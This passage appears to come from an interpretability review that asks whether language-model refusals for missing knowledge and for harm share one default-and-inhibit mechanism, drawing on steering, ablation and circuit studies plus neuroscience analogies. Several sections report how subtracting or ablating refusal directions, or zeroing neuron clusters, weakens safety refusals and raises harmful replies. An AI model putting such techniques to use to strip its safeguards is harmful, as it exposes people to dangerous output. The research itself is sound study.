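Steering with the missing-knowledge or harm direction also changed how the model handled the other two kinds of prompt. Steering with the ambiguity direction changed its refusals of questions about invented things, but not its refusals of harmful requests. In one example, Itai and colleagues asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a real film. Qwen said it couldn't recall such a character, but after they subtracted the harm direction, it named an actress who does not exist. Weakening safety refusal can evidently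 also remove the caution that prevents a hallucination.

Yet the missing-knowledge and harm directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.190 at the layers where they worked best. For ambiguity, the similarity was 0.163 with missing knowledge and 0.092 with harm. Even a small overlap could be enough to matter, because subtracting 16 units of the harm direction also subtracts about 3 units (16 × 0.19) along the missing-knowledge direction, and Itai and colleagues found that even small pushes along that direction had a noticeable effect. The calculation is approximate because the two directions come from slightly different layers.

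Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain why harm affects ambiguity but not the reverse. The difference in strength between the two kinds of refusal might explain it. Qwen refused every harmful test prompt before steering, and its activations on harmful and harmless prompts were much further apart, relative to their spread, than those on invented and real names. Steering strong enough to reverse a borderline knowledge refusal could therefore be too weak to reverse a firm safety refusal.

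This may also reconcile the result with Aaliyan's. Ablation removes only as much of the safety direction as is present, which may be hardly any when the question is about an unknown person. Subtracting a fixed 16 units goes well beyond removing it. The ablation therefore suggests that knowledge refusals don't normally depend on the safety direction, although the subtraction shows that they are sensitive to it, perhaps only at values the model wouldn't reach without intervention.

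### A common core in many kinds of refusal

A model may also decline for reasons other than missing knowledge or harm. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, which included hate speech, professional advice, incomplete requests, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat it as human. They did not include missing knowledge as a separate category.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, with safety and policy refusals more like one another than like the rest. These similarities don't reliably show either that the directions are different, as Joad and colleagues stress, or that they overlap, because ten of the 11 directions subtract the same pool of harmless prompts. If three averages have no special relation to one another and are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The lines from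 any one of them to the other two meet at 60°, and the cosine of 60° is 0.5. A shared baseline can thus produce a typical similarity of about 0.5 between directions computed from unrelated sets of prompts.

Steering produced more uniform results. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. The style of the refusals varied. The direction for questions that treat the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Because the model refuses nearly everything at these steering strengths, the results could hide real differences in how the directions work.

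Ablation showed more separation between safety and non-safety refusals. After the main safety direction was ablated, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety prompts. Ablating a more general direction, computed from a mixture of all 11 sets, ended 70% to 87% of refusals in a pooled test. Ablating the main safety direction ended only 2% to 14% in the same test, which is hard to reconcile with the report that ablating it made safety refusals collapse.

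The best evidence that the two kinds of refusal share machinery comes from sparse autoencoders. Among the refusal features that Joad and colleagues identified, a small core recurred across prompt sets, while a larger number, such as those for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. Some core features seemed to represent harm when judged by one set of prompts and a lack of ability when judged by another. We would expect this if the features represent declining in general, but it could also mean that the labels are unreliable.

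### A common exit does not reveal the way in

These studies make it likely that different refusals share some processing close to the output, even if the high similarities overstate how much. What they share may depend on the replies being worded similarly. In Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all knowledge refusals open with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff, and Kazei found that the probe for these refusals mostly detects that opening. He did not test whether the resulting direction overlaps with safety refusal.

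None of this shows whether a refusal is on by default. To see why, suppose that the activation vector on a prompt is

*x* = *m* + *D* *r*

where *r* is the vector that the refusal features add, *D* is how active they are, and *m* is everything else. Subtracting the average on answered prompts from the average on refused ones gives

difference in *m* + (*D* when refusing − *D* when answering) × *r*

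In both the toy default circuit and the toy detector from earlier, *D* is 1 for an unfamiliar name and 0 for a familiar one. For an unfamiliar name, the second term is therefore 1 × *r* in both circuits, so a refusal adds the same vector whether the model switched it on or failed to switch it off.

The first term, the difference in *m*, includes the evidence that led to the refusal, but it can't distinguish a default circuit from a detector if familiarity and unfamiliarity are opposite ends of one axis. Refused prompts should lack familiarity features under a default circuit and have unfamiliarity features under a detector, but on a single axis these two cases look the same after subtraction.

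Two kinds of refusal can share a direction even if different circuits produce them. Claude may be an example. Its "can't answer" features and its refusal features for harmful requests both raise the logit of "I", so their directions should overlap near the output, even if the first are active by default and the second depend on a detector. They would overlap in the same way if both were active by default or both depended on detectors.

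### The experiment that would decide

To learn whether the two refusals share a default, researchers would have to intervene on the features that feed into them. They could raise known-entity features on a harmful request and see whether the safety refusal weakens. They could also raise benign-request features on a question about an unknown person and see whether the knowledge refusal weakens. Setting the benign-request features to zero on an ordinary harmless request would separate the remaining possibilities.

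| Arrangement | Raise known-entity features on a harmful request | Raise benign-request features on a question about an unknown person | Set benign-request features to zero on a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One default refusal that either kind of evidence suppresses | Refusal weakens | Refusal weakens | Refusal may return |
| Two defaults with a common exit | No change | No change | Safety refusal returns |
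| A knowledge default and a harm detector with a common exit | No change | No change | No change |

The harmful requests should mention an unfamiliar name, so that the known-entity features start out inactive. Researchers could then set those features to the values they have when the same request mentions a famous person. They should change the features only at the name's tokens, to avoid acting directly on the final stage that both kinds of refusal share.

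The reply alone would not be enough to judge the result, because a firm safety refusal could lose half its strength and the model would still refuse. Other features may also take over producing the refusal. Joad and colleagues cite another group's work on "hydra" features, which take no part in a refusal until someone suppresses the features that normally produce it.

A limited search found no study that ran any of these tests. The first could be done now in Gemma 2, where Ferrando and colleagues have already identified known-entity features. The second and third need benign-request features that suppress refusal, and nobody has reported finding any.

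The closest existing result is from Itai and colleagues, who changed how Qwen handled harmful and harmless requests by steering it with the missing-knowledge direction. They computed that direction at the last token of the prompt, where it can contain both the evidence that a name is unfamiliar and the refusal that follows. Subtracting it might make a name seem familiar, or it might weaken the output stage that both kinds of refusal share, whether or not the name is familiar. Only the first effect would be evidence of a shared default.

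Researchers could run a rougher version of the first test without steering by making the same harmful request about a famous person and an invented one, then comparing the activity of the safety-refusal features. Claude's bleach-and-ammonia refusal hints at what they might find, since the model refuses despite being familiar with both substances. Lindsey and colleagues did not report whether the known-entity features were active on that prompt.

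## One type of mechanism or several that look alike

Knowledge refusals and safety refusals could share their last stage and still come from different circuits. Whether they would then count as one mechanism depends on what "the same mechanism" means. It can mean reuse, where the same features produce both kinds of refusal. It can mean a shared organisation, where different features affect one another in the same pattern. Or it can mean only a shared description, where both behaviours fit a phrase such as "declines unless it has a reason to answer".

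### Reusing the same parts

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. In a refusal circuit, the entities are features, the activities are raising and lowering other features, and the organisation is the pattern of positive and negative edges. Two refusals would be fully the same mechanism only if all three matched. Some open models seem to share a refusal direction, but this is at most a match between entities near the output, and what acts on those entities could still differ.

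Other definitions are less strict. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "mechanism" for the organisation of a model's activations, its representational units or the operations on them, provided that together they produce a behaviour. A shared direction that produces refusals could count as a common mechanism under this definition. Philosophers don't agree on one definition either. *Mechanisms in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with one from 1996 and reports that definitions multiplied within a decade.

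Evidence of reuse also depends on how finely researchers divide a model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components stay much the same across examples of a task, but also overlap heavily between tasks, because they consist largely of the same MLP sublayers. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. Finding the same late MLP sublayers in both kinds of refusal would therefore be poor evidence, on its own, of a common mechanism, and finding different neurons would be equally poor evidence of separate ones.

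Repeated searches for one circuit can also return different parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested this with a task that a model could solve by retrieval or by a memorised mapping, depending on the first token of the prompt. Separate ablations in six small transformers had confirmed that the two routes relied on different components. Circuits from repeated searches of one route had an overlap of 0.789 (the number of components they shared divided by the number that appeared in either). Yet each circuit worked almost perfectly on prompts used to find another, with a transfer score of 0.999. Circuits from different routes differed in both their parts and their function.

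This suggests a better test of reuse than comparing lists of features. Researchers could find a circuit using questions about unknown people, disable the rest of the model, and see whether the circuit still refuses harmful requests. They would also need to test harmless requests, to catch a circuit that declines everything.

### The same organisation in different parts

Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue that an explanation can omit what the parts are made of, as long as it describes which parts act on which. By that standard, the "can't answer" features and the unknown-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be two instances of one type. A chat activates the first group and a name activates the second, and evidence that the model knows the subject suppresses both.

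Biologists have long compared circuits in this way. In *Network Motifs: Simple Building Blocks of Complex Networks*, Milo and colleagues (2002) counted small patterns of connections in networks of genes, neurons, food webs and electronic circuits. They called a pattern a motif only if it was much more common there than in random networks with the same number of connections at each node.

One of these motifs is the feedforward loop, in which a part affects its target both directly and through an intermediate. Uri Alon calls the loop coherent if both routes raise the target or both lower it. Lindsey and colleagues describe one in the Dallas circuit, where "Texas" features raise the logit of "Austin" both directly and through features for saying "Austin". Claude's response to familiar names also fits the definition, because known-entity features lower the "can't answer" response both directly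 and through the unknown-name features.

Nobody appears to have compared the number of default-and-inhibit circuits with the number expected by chance. Counting the signs of connections alone would not be very informative, because a feature with two inputs, each positive or negative at random, has a 50% chance of having one of each. A useful count would include only cases where the positive input is enough to keep the response active and the negative input is enough to stop it.

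### Release from inhibition in brains and embryos

The basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select movements, contain a well-tested example of a default that other signals suppress. Neurons in one output region, the substantia nigra pars reticulata, fire continuously and inhibit the area that triggers rapid eye movements. When neurons in the striatum inhibit these nigral neurons, the eye movement can go ahead. In the 1980s, Hikosaka and Wurtz silenced the nigral neurons in monkeys with a drug, and the animals made eye movements they could not suppress.

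Gene regulation has a similar arrangement, the double-negative gate, in which one repressor switches off another. In the early sea urchin embryo, the repressor HesC keeps a set of skeleton-forming genes inactive in most cells. In the few cells that will build the skeleton, a second repressor, Pmar1, switches off HesC, and the genes become active. Eric Davidson's group found that blocking HesC activated these genes in cells where they are normally inactive, as expected if HesC keeps them off by default.

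These cases show that very different parts can be organised in the same way. Neuroscientists can record nigral neurons in a resting animal and see that they are already firing, but Lindsey and colleagues did not make the comparable measurement in Claude, which would be to record the "can't answer" features on a neutral prompt. Nigral neurons can also fire without input from other cells, whereas general chat features seem to drive Claude's default.

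The last step also differs. Nigral neurons and HesC directly inhibit the alternative response, while Claude's "can't answer" features promote an apology that competes with the answer for the next token. The common pattern is therefore that a default is suppressed, but researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the definition should include the final competition.

### Why a shared pattern does not fix the function

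Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network Motifs: Structure Does Not Determine Function*, modelled another common motif, the bi-fan, in which two regulators each control the same two targets. The same wiring could respond quite differently depending on the strengths and rates in the model. They concluded that researchers can't infer a motif's function from its connections alone.

The toy model has the same property. Let the declining response receive positive input from chat context *A* and from unfamiliarity *U*, and negative input from knowledge *K*:

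*D* = max(0, *a*·*A* + *b*·*U* − 1.5·*K*)

As before, the model declines if *D* is above the answer score of 0.7. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, an unfamiliar name in a chat (*A* = 1) gives *D* = 1.2 and a familiar one gives *D* = 0. Swapping the weights, so that *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1, changes neither result. But when neither *U* nor *K* is active, *D* is 1 with the first weights and only 0.2 with the second. The first circuit therefore declines by default, while the second works as a detector and declines only when *U* is active, although their diagrams have the same three arrows with the same signs.

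A motif may also have a function in one kind of system that it lacks in another. In gene networks, some coherent feedforward loops filter out brief signals because the intermediate protein takes time to build up. A transformer computes each feature once at each token, so a loop at one token cannot filter signals this way. In Claude, the loop's second route could make suppression more reliable, but nobody has tested whether the model needs both routes.

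### The same behaviour from different circuits

The easiest similarity to establish between circuits is that they fit the same description, but it is also the least informative. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks trained to track whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer well enough contained two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1.

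The same study compared language models on the task of working out which of two people receives something. OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to pass the threshold, while five models with the same architecture needed two. Those five differed only in their random seed, yet with a stricter threshold some needed two heads and others three. Circuit size is an imperfect sign of a different mechanism, because it can change when a network's performance does not. The results still show that equal accuracy is weak evidence that two models use the same circuit.

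### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that convention unavoidably plays a part in deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type and where one mechanism ends. For example, studies of patients such as Henry Molaison led psychologists to divide memory into several kinds, because structures in the medial temporal lobe support conscious recall of facts and events while other structures support other forms of memory. This division is essential for explaining which abilities a patient has lost, but less important for studying how much people remember in everyday life.

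A developer can treat all refusals as one kind when predicting whether the next reply will be a refusal. But to reduce refusals of harmless requests without causing more hallucinations, the developer needs to separate refusals by what activates them.

Researchers also rely on convention when they group features into supernodes. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a published human annotation puts 21 features into five groups. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used an automated method to put 458 features into eight groups. They tried to change the model's answer from the capital of each of 49 other states to Austin, and succeeded for 40 states with their own groups and 38 with the human ones, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either grouping.

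Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, adjust how fine the groups are based on the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, their method might merge neighbouring southern states into one group but keep Texas separate. This makes sense for explaining one answer, but it makes circuits harder to compare, because a group's boundaries may change with the question.

The categories used to sort features can even hide a type of circuit. Birardi and Paulo use four roles: representing a particular word, representing a family of related words, representing a relation or general context, and promoting a particular output. None of these covers suppressing another feature, so a known-entity feature would probably be classified by the concept it represents, without any record of what it suppresses. Birardi and Paulo describe the four roles as a deliberate simplification of a finer structure.

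The classification still isn't arbitrary, because although researchers choose which differences interest them, experiments can show whether those differences exist. When Birardi and Paulo replaced their groups with random features, matched in number and layer, the answer didn't change to Austin for any of the 49 states. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly for philosophers helping the field clarify its concepts.

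### Four candidates and four tests

Shared organisation is the most useful sense of "one type" for comparing Claude's defaults with its safety refusals. Mechanisms can share an organisation while using different features, and the claim that they share one could still be false. The table applies the four tests for a default-and-inhibit circuit to each candidate.

| Candidate | Response active on neutral inputs | Suppressor lowers the response | Removing the suppressor restores the response | Removing the default drive abolishes the response |
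|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can't answer" | Untested | Shown in Claude | Shown in part in Claude, with very strong steering | Untested |
| Unknown names | Contradicted in Gemma 2, untested in Claude | Shown in Claude | Shown in Claude, with very strong steering | Untested |
| Hallucination | Untested | Shown on one Claude prompt | Shown on one Claude prompt, with very strong steering | Untested |
| Safety refusal | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

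The only contradiction comes from the song titles that Ferrando and colleagues used, and it is qualified because other familiarity features might have suppressed the response. The harmful request that Claude did not recognise at first gives a similar result against safety refusal, but that cell still counts as untested because the prompt may not have been neutral.

No candidate has passed either of the tests that involve the default itself (the first and last columns). All the positive results concern suppression, so the evidence for "inhibit" is much better than the evidence for "default".

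### Why hallucination is a failure and not another instance

The hallucination row contains no independent evidence for this type of mechanism, because both of its positive results come from the question about Andrej Karpathy, where familiarity suppressed the same "can't answer" response as in the first row. Counting hallucination as another default-and-inhibit circuit would count that circuit twice.

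In the nigral experiment, the monkeys' unwanted eye movements came from the ordinary circuit with one part silenced, so explaining them doesn't require a second type of mechanism. Claude's wrong answer about Karpathy similarly seems to come from the ordinary circuit with its suppressor active at the wrong time.

Whether a reply is a hallucination also depends partly on facts outside the model. If Karpathy had been an author of the ImageNet paper but Claude's training data had not included that fact, the same internal activity would have produced a true answer by luck. A hallucination can also result from a refusal that is active but too weak, so the label doesn't identify a single circuit either.

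### Inhibition in an unrelated task

If an inhibitory connection were enough to make a circuit default-and-inhibit, almost every circuit would count. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated tracing circuits, grouping their parts and describing the groups. They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". The method uses MLP neurons instead of sparse features, and groups neurons that respond to similar parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the output.

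Of the 25 clusters that Arora and colleagues tested on the Dallas prompt, 11 have labels beginning with "not", which mark them as suppressing some set of answers. Promoting and suppressing clusters separate neatly partly because the method avoids grouping neurons with opposite effects. But the suppressing neurons are real parts of the model, and they appear in a task unrelated to refusal.

The suppressing clusters had small effects. Without intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "not southern capitals" cluster to zero raised this to 98.4%, and removing any one of the other ten suppressing clusters left it between 95.3% and 96.9%. By comparison, removing a promoting cluster for Dallas and Texas cut the probability to 52.7%, and removing one for the first token of a capital made "Texas" the top answer.

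A small change in a probability near 100% can correspond to a larger change in the logits, but that explains only part of the gap. The rise from 96.5% to 98.4% increases the odds of "Austin" from about 28:1 to about 62:1, a change of 0.8 in log-odds. Raising the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt changed the difference between the logits of "Chess" and "I" by about 11. The two interventions aren't equivalent, because the first removed a cluster and the second multiplied the activity of a group by five.

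Even the sign of the effect was inconsistent. On a matching question whose answer is Atlanta, removing the "not southern capitals" cluster lowered the probability of that answer to 26.6%, compared with about 34% under several ablations that had little effect. Atlanta is a southern capital, so removing a cluster that suppresses such answers should have raised its probability. The cluster's label summarises its effects across many prompts and can be wrong about a particular one.

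Claude contains inhibition of this everyday kind too. Lindsey and colleagues often found features in late layers that activate just before a particular word and make it less likely. One lowers the probability of "Austin" when that is the likely next token. They suspect that such features regulate confidence but don't know why the features are so common. These features suppress an answer that specific evidence has already promoted, which is almost the reverse of evidence suppressing a default.

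Arora and colleagues also studied prompts that sometimes led Llama to give harmful advice about medication. Setting one cluster of 13 neurons to zero raised the share of harmful replies from 28% to 88%, although incoherent replies also rose, from 5% to 21%. The cluster responds to the word "pills", so it looks more like part of a detector than a default.

A second cluster, which responds to the word "ridiculous" in a user's complaint, had the opposite effect and may suppress caution. Setting it to zero cut harmful replies to 12%, and doubling its activity raised them to 90%. But these figures measure only the replies, so they don't show whether the second cluster suppresses the first or promotes harmful advice in some other way. Even if it does suppress the first, it would not be the suppressor in a default refusal circuit, because that suppressor would respond to evidence that a request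 is benign, and a complaint is not such evidence.

### The case for one type

Researchers have found apparent defaults in quite different settings, such as Claude's "can't answer" response and the "No" that Gemma3-27B gives in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Two companies trained these models separately, and the responses differ in content. If training repeatedly produces the same arrangement, a common type of mechanism is a better explanation than coincidence.

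It is also plausible that training produces this arrangement because known names are easier to detect than unknown ones. Each known name appears in the training data, but unknown names have little in common except that the model has not learned about them, so a feature that detects them all is hard to learn. A model can instead treat names as unfamiliar by default and learn the exceptions.

The same reasoning, however, predicts a detector for harm. Harmful requests often have recognisable content, such as weapons, poisons or fraud, while harmless requests have little in common except the absence of harm. Harmful requests are so easier to learn as exceptions, and the graphs of Claude's safety refusals do run from specific dangers to refusal. There are also fewer independent examples than there seem to be, because Claude's two defaults belong to a single circuit.

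### The case for several types

One argument for several types of mechanism is that the wiring differs. The evidence so far suggests that familiarity suppresses the "can't answer" response, whereas detected harm promotes safety refusal. The causes in training may also differ, since base models already distinguish known from unknown names, while developers strengthen safety refusals during finetuning. In the open models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the push towards answering builds up before the push towards declining, which suggests another arrangement.

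Much of this is compatible with a shared organisation. Different inputs and origins don't make the mechanisms different types, since nigral neurons and sea urchin genes differ in both and still share an organisation. Neither the order of events in the open models nor the graphs of harmful prompts can rule out a default.

Researchers have traced a path from harm to refusal and shown that inhibiting harm features weakens refusal features. The benign-request suppressor is still hypothetical, so it is more reasonable to classify safety refusal as a detector for now and revise that if someone finds a suppressor. Claude's "can't answer" and unknown-name responses can provisionally share a type, though neither has passed the neutral-input test.

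### What the label should predict

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires the field's explanations to be falsifiable as well as causal. "Default-and-inhibit" meets that standard only if it leads to predictions about cases researchers have not used to support it. Two kinds of question would make good tests, both unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name.

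A false premise is one such reason, as when a user asks in which year Michael Jordan won Wimbledon. If familiarity suppresses a default refusal, the model should accept the premise and invent a year more readily for Jordan than for the unknown Michael Batkin. But if the model has a mechanism for detecting contradictions, it should be more likely to correct the question about Jordan, because recognizing the false premise requires knowledge of his career.

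Researchers could help separate these accounts by setting the known-entity features to zero on the Jordan question and checking how the wording of the reply changes. If the model had been inventing a year because those features suppressed the default, it should now say that it can't confirm any such win. If it had been correcting the user because it detected the contradiction, it might stop doing so. Both effects could occur in the same model, so researchers would need to test each prompt separately.

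The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant corrects a user's assumption. Lindsey and colleagues note that a feature can combine several aspects of meaning, and that different aspects matter on different prompts. The same features might therefore be active by default when a name is unknown but depend on a detector when a premise is false. Researchers would then have to classify the circuit separately for each kind of prompt, because the features alone would not determine its type.

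Two of the benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues used already cover the other reason, missing context. Their classifier, trained on the circuit's contributions across all three benchmarks, also made decisions more accurate for all 12 models on two new sets of questions, by 6.9 percentage points on average. This supports reuse, because the same components carried useful information about new questions. It is no evidence of a shared organisation, since a classifier can combine signals from defaults and detectors without distinguishing them.

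To test whether familiarity suppresses a default refusal here too, researchers could take a passage about a famous person that doesn't answer the question, then replace the name with an invented one throughout. If familiarity does suppress refusal, the famous version should produce more unsupported answers and less activity in the features that promote declining. If the model instead detects a mismatch between the question and the passage, changing the name should make little difference. The questions should be ones the model can't answer from memory, because otherwise it might answer correctly about the famous person without using the passage.
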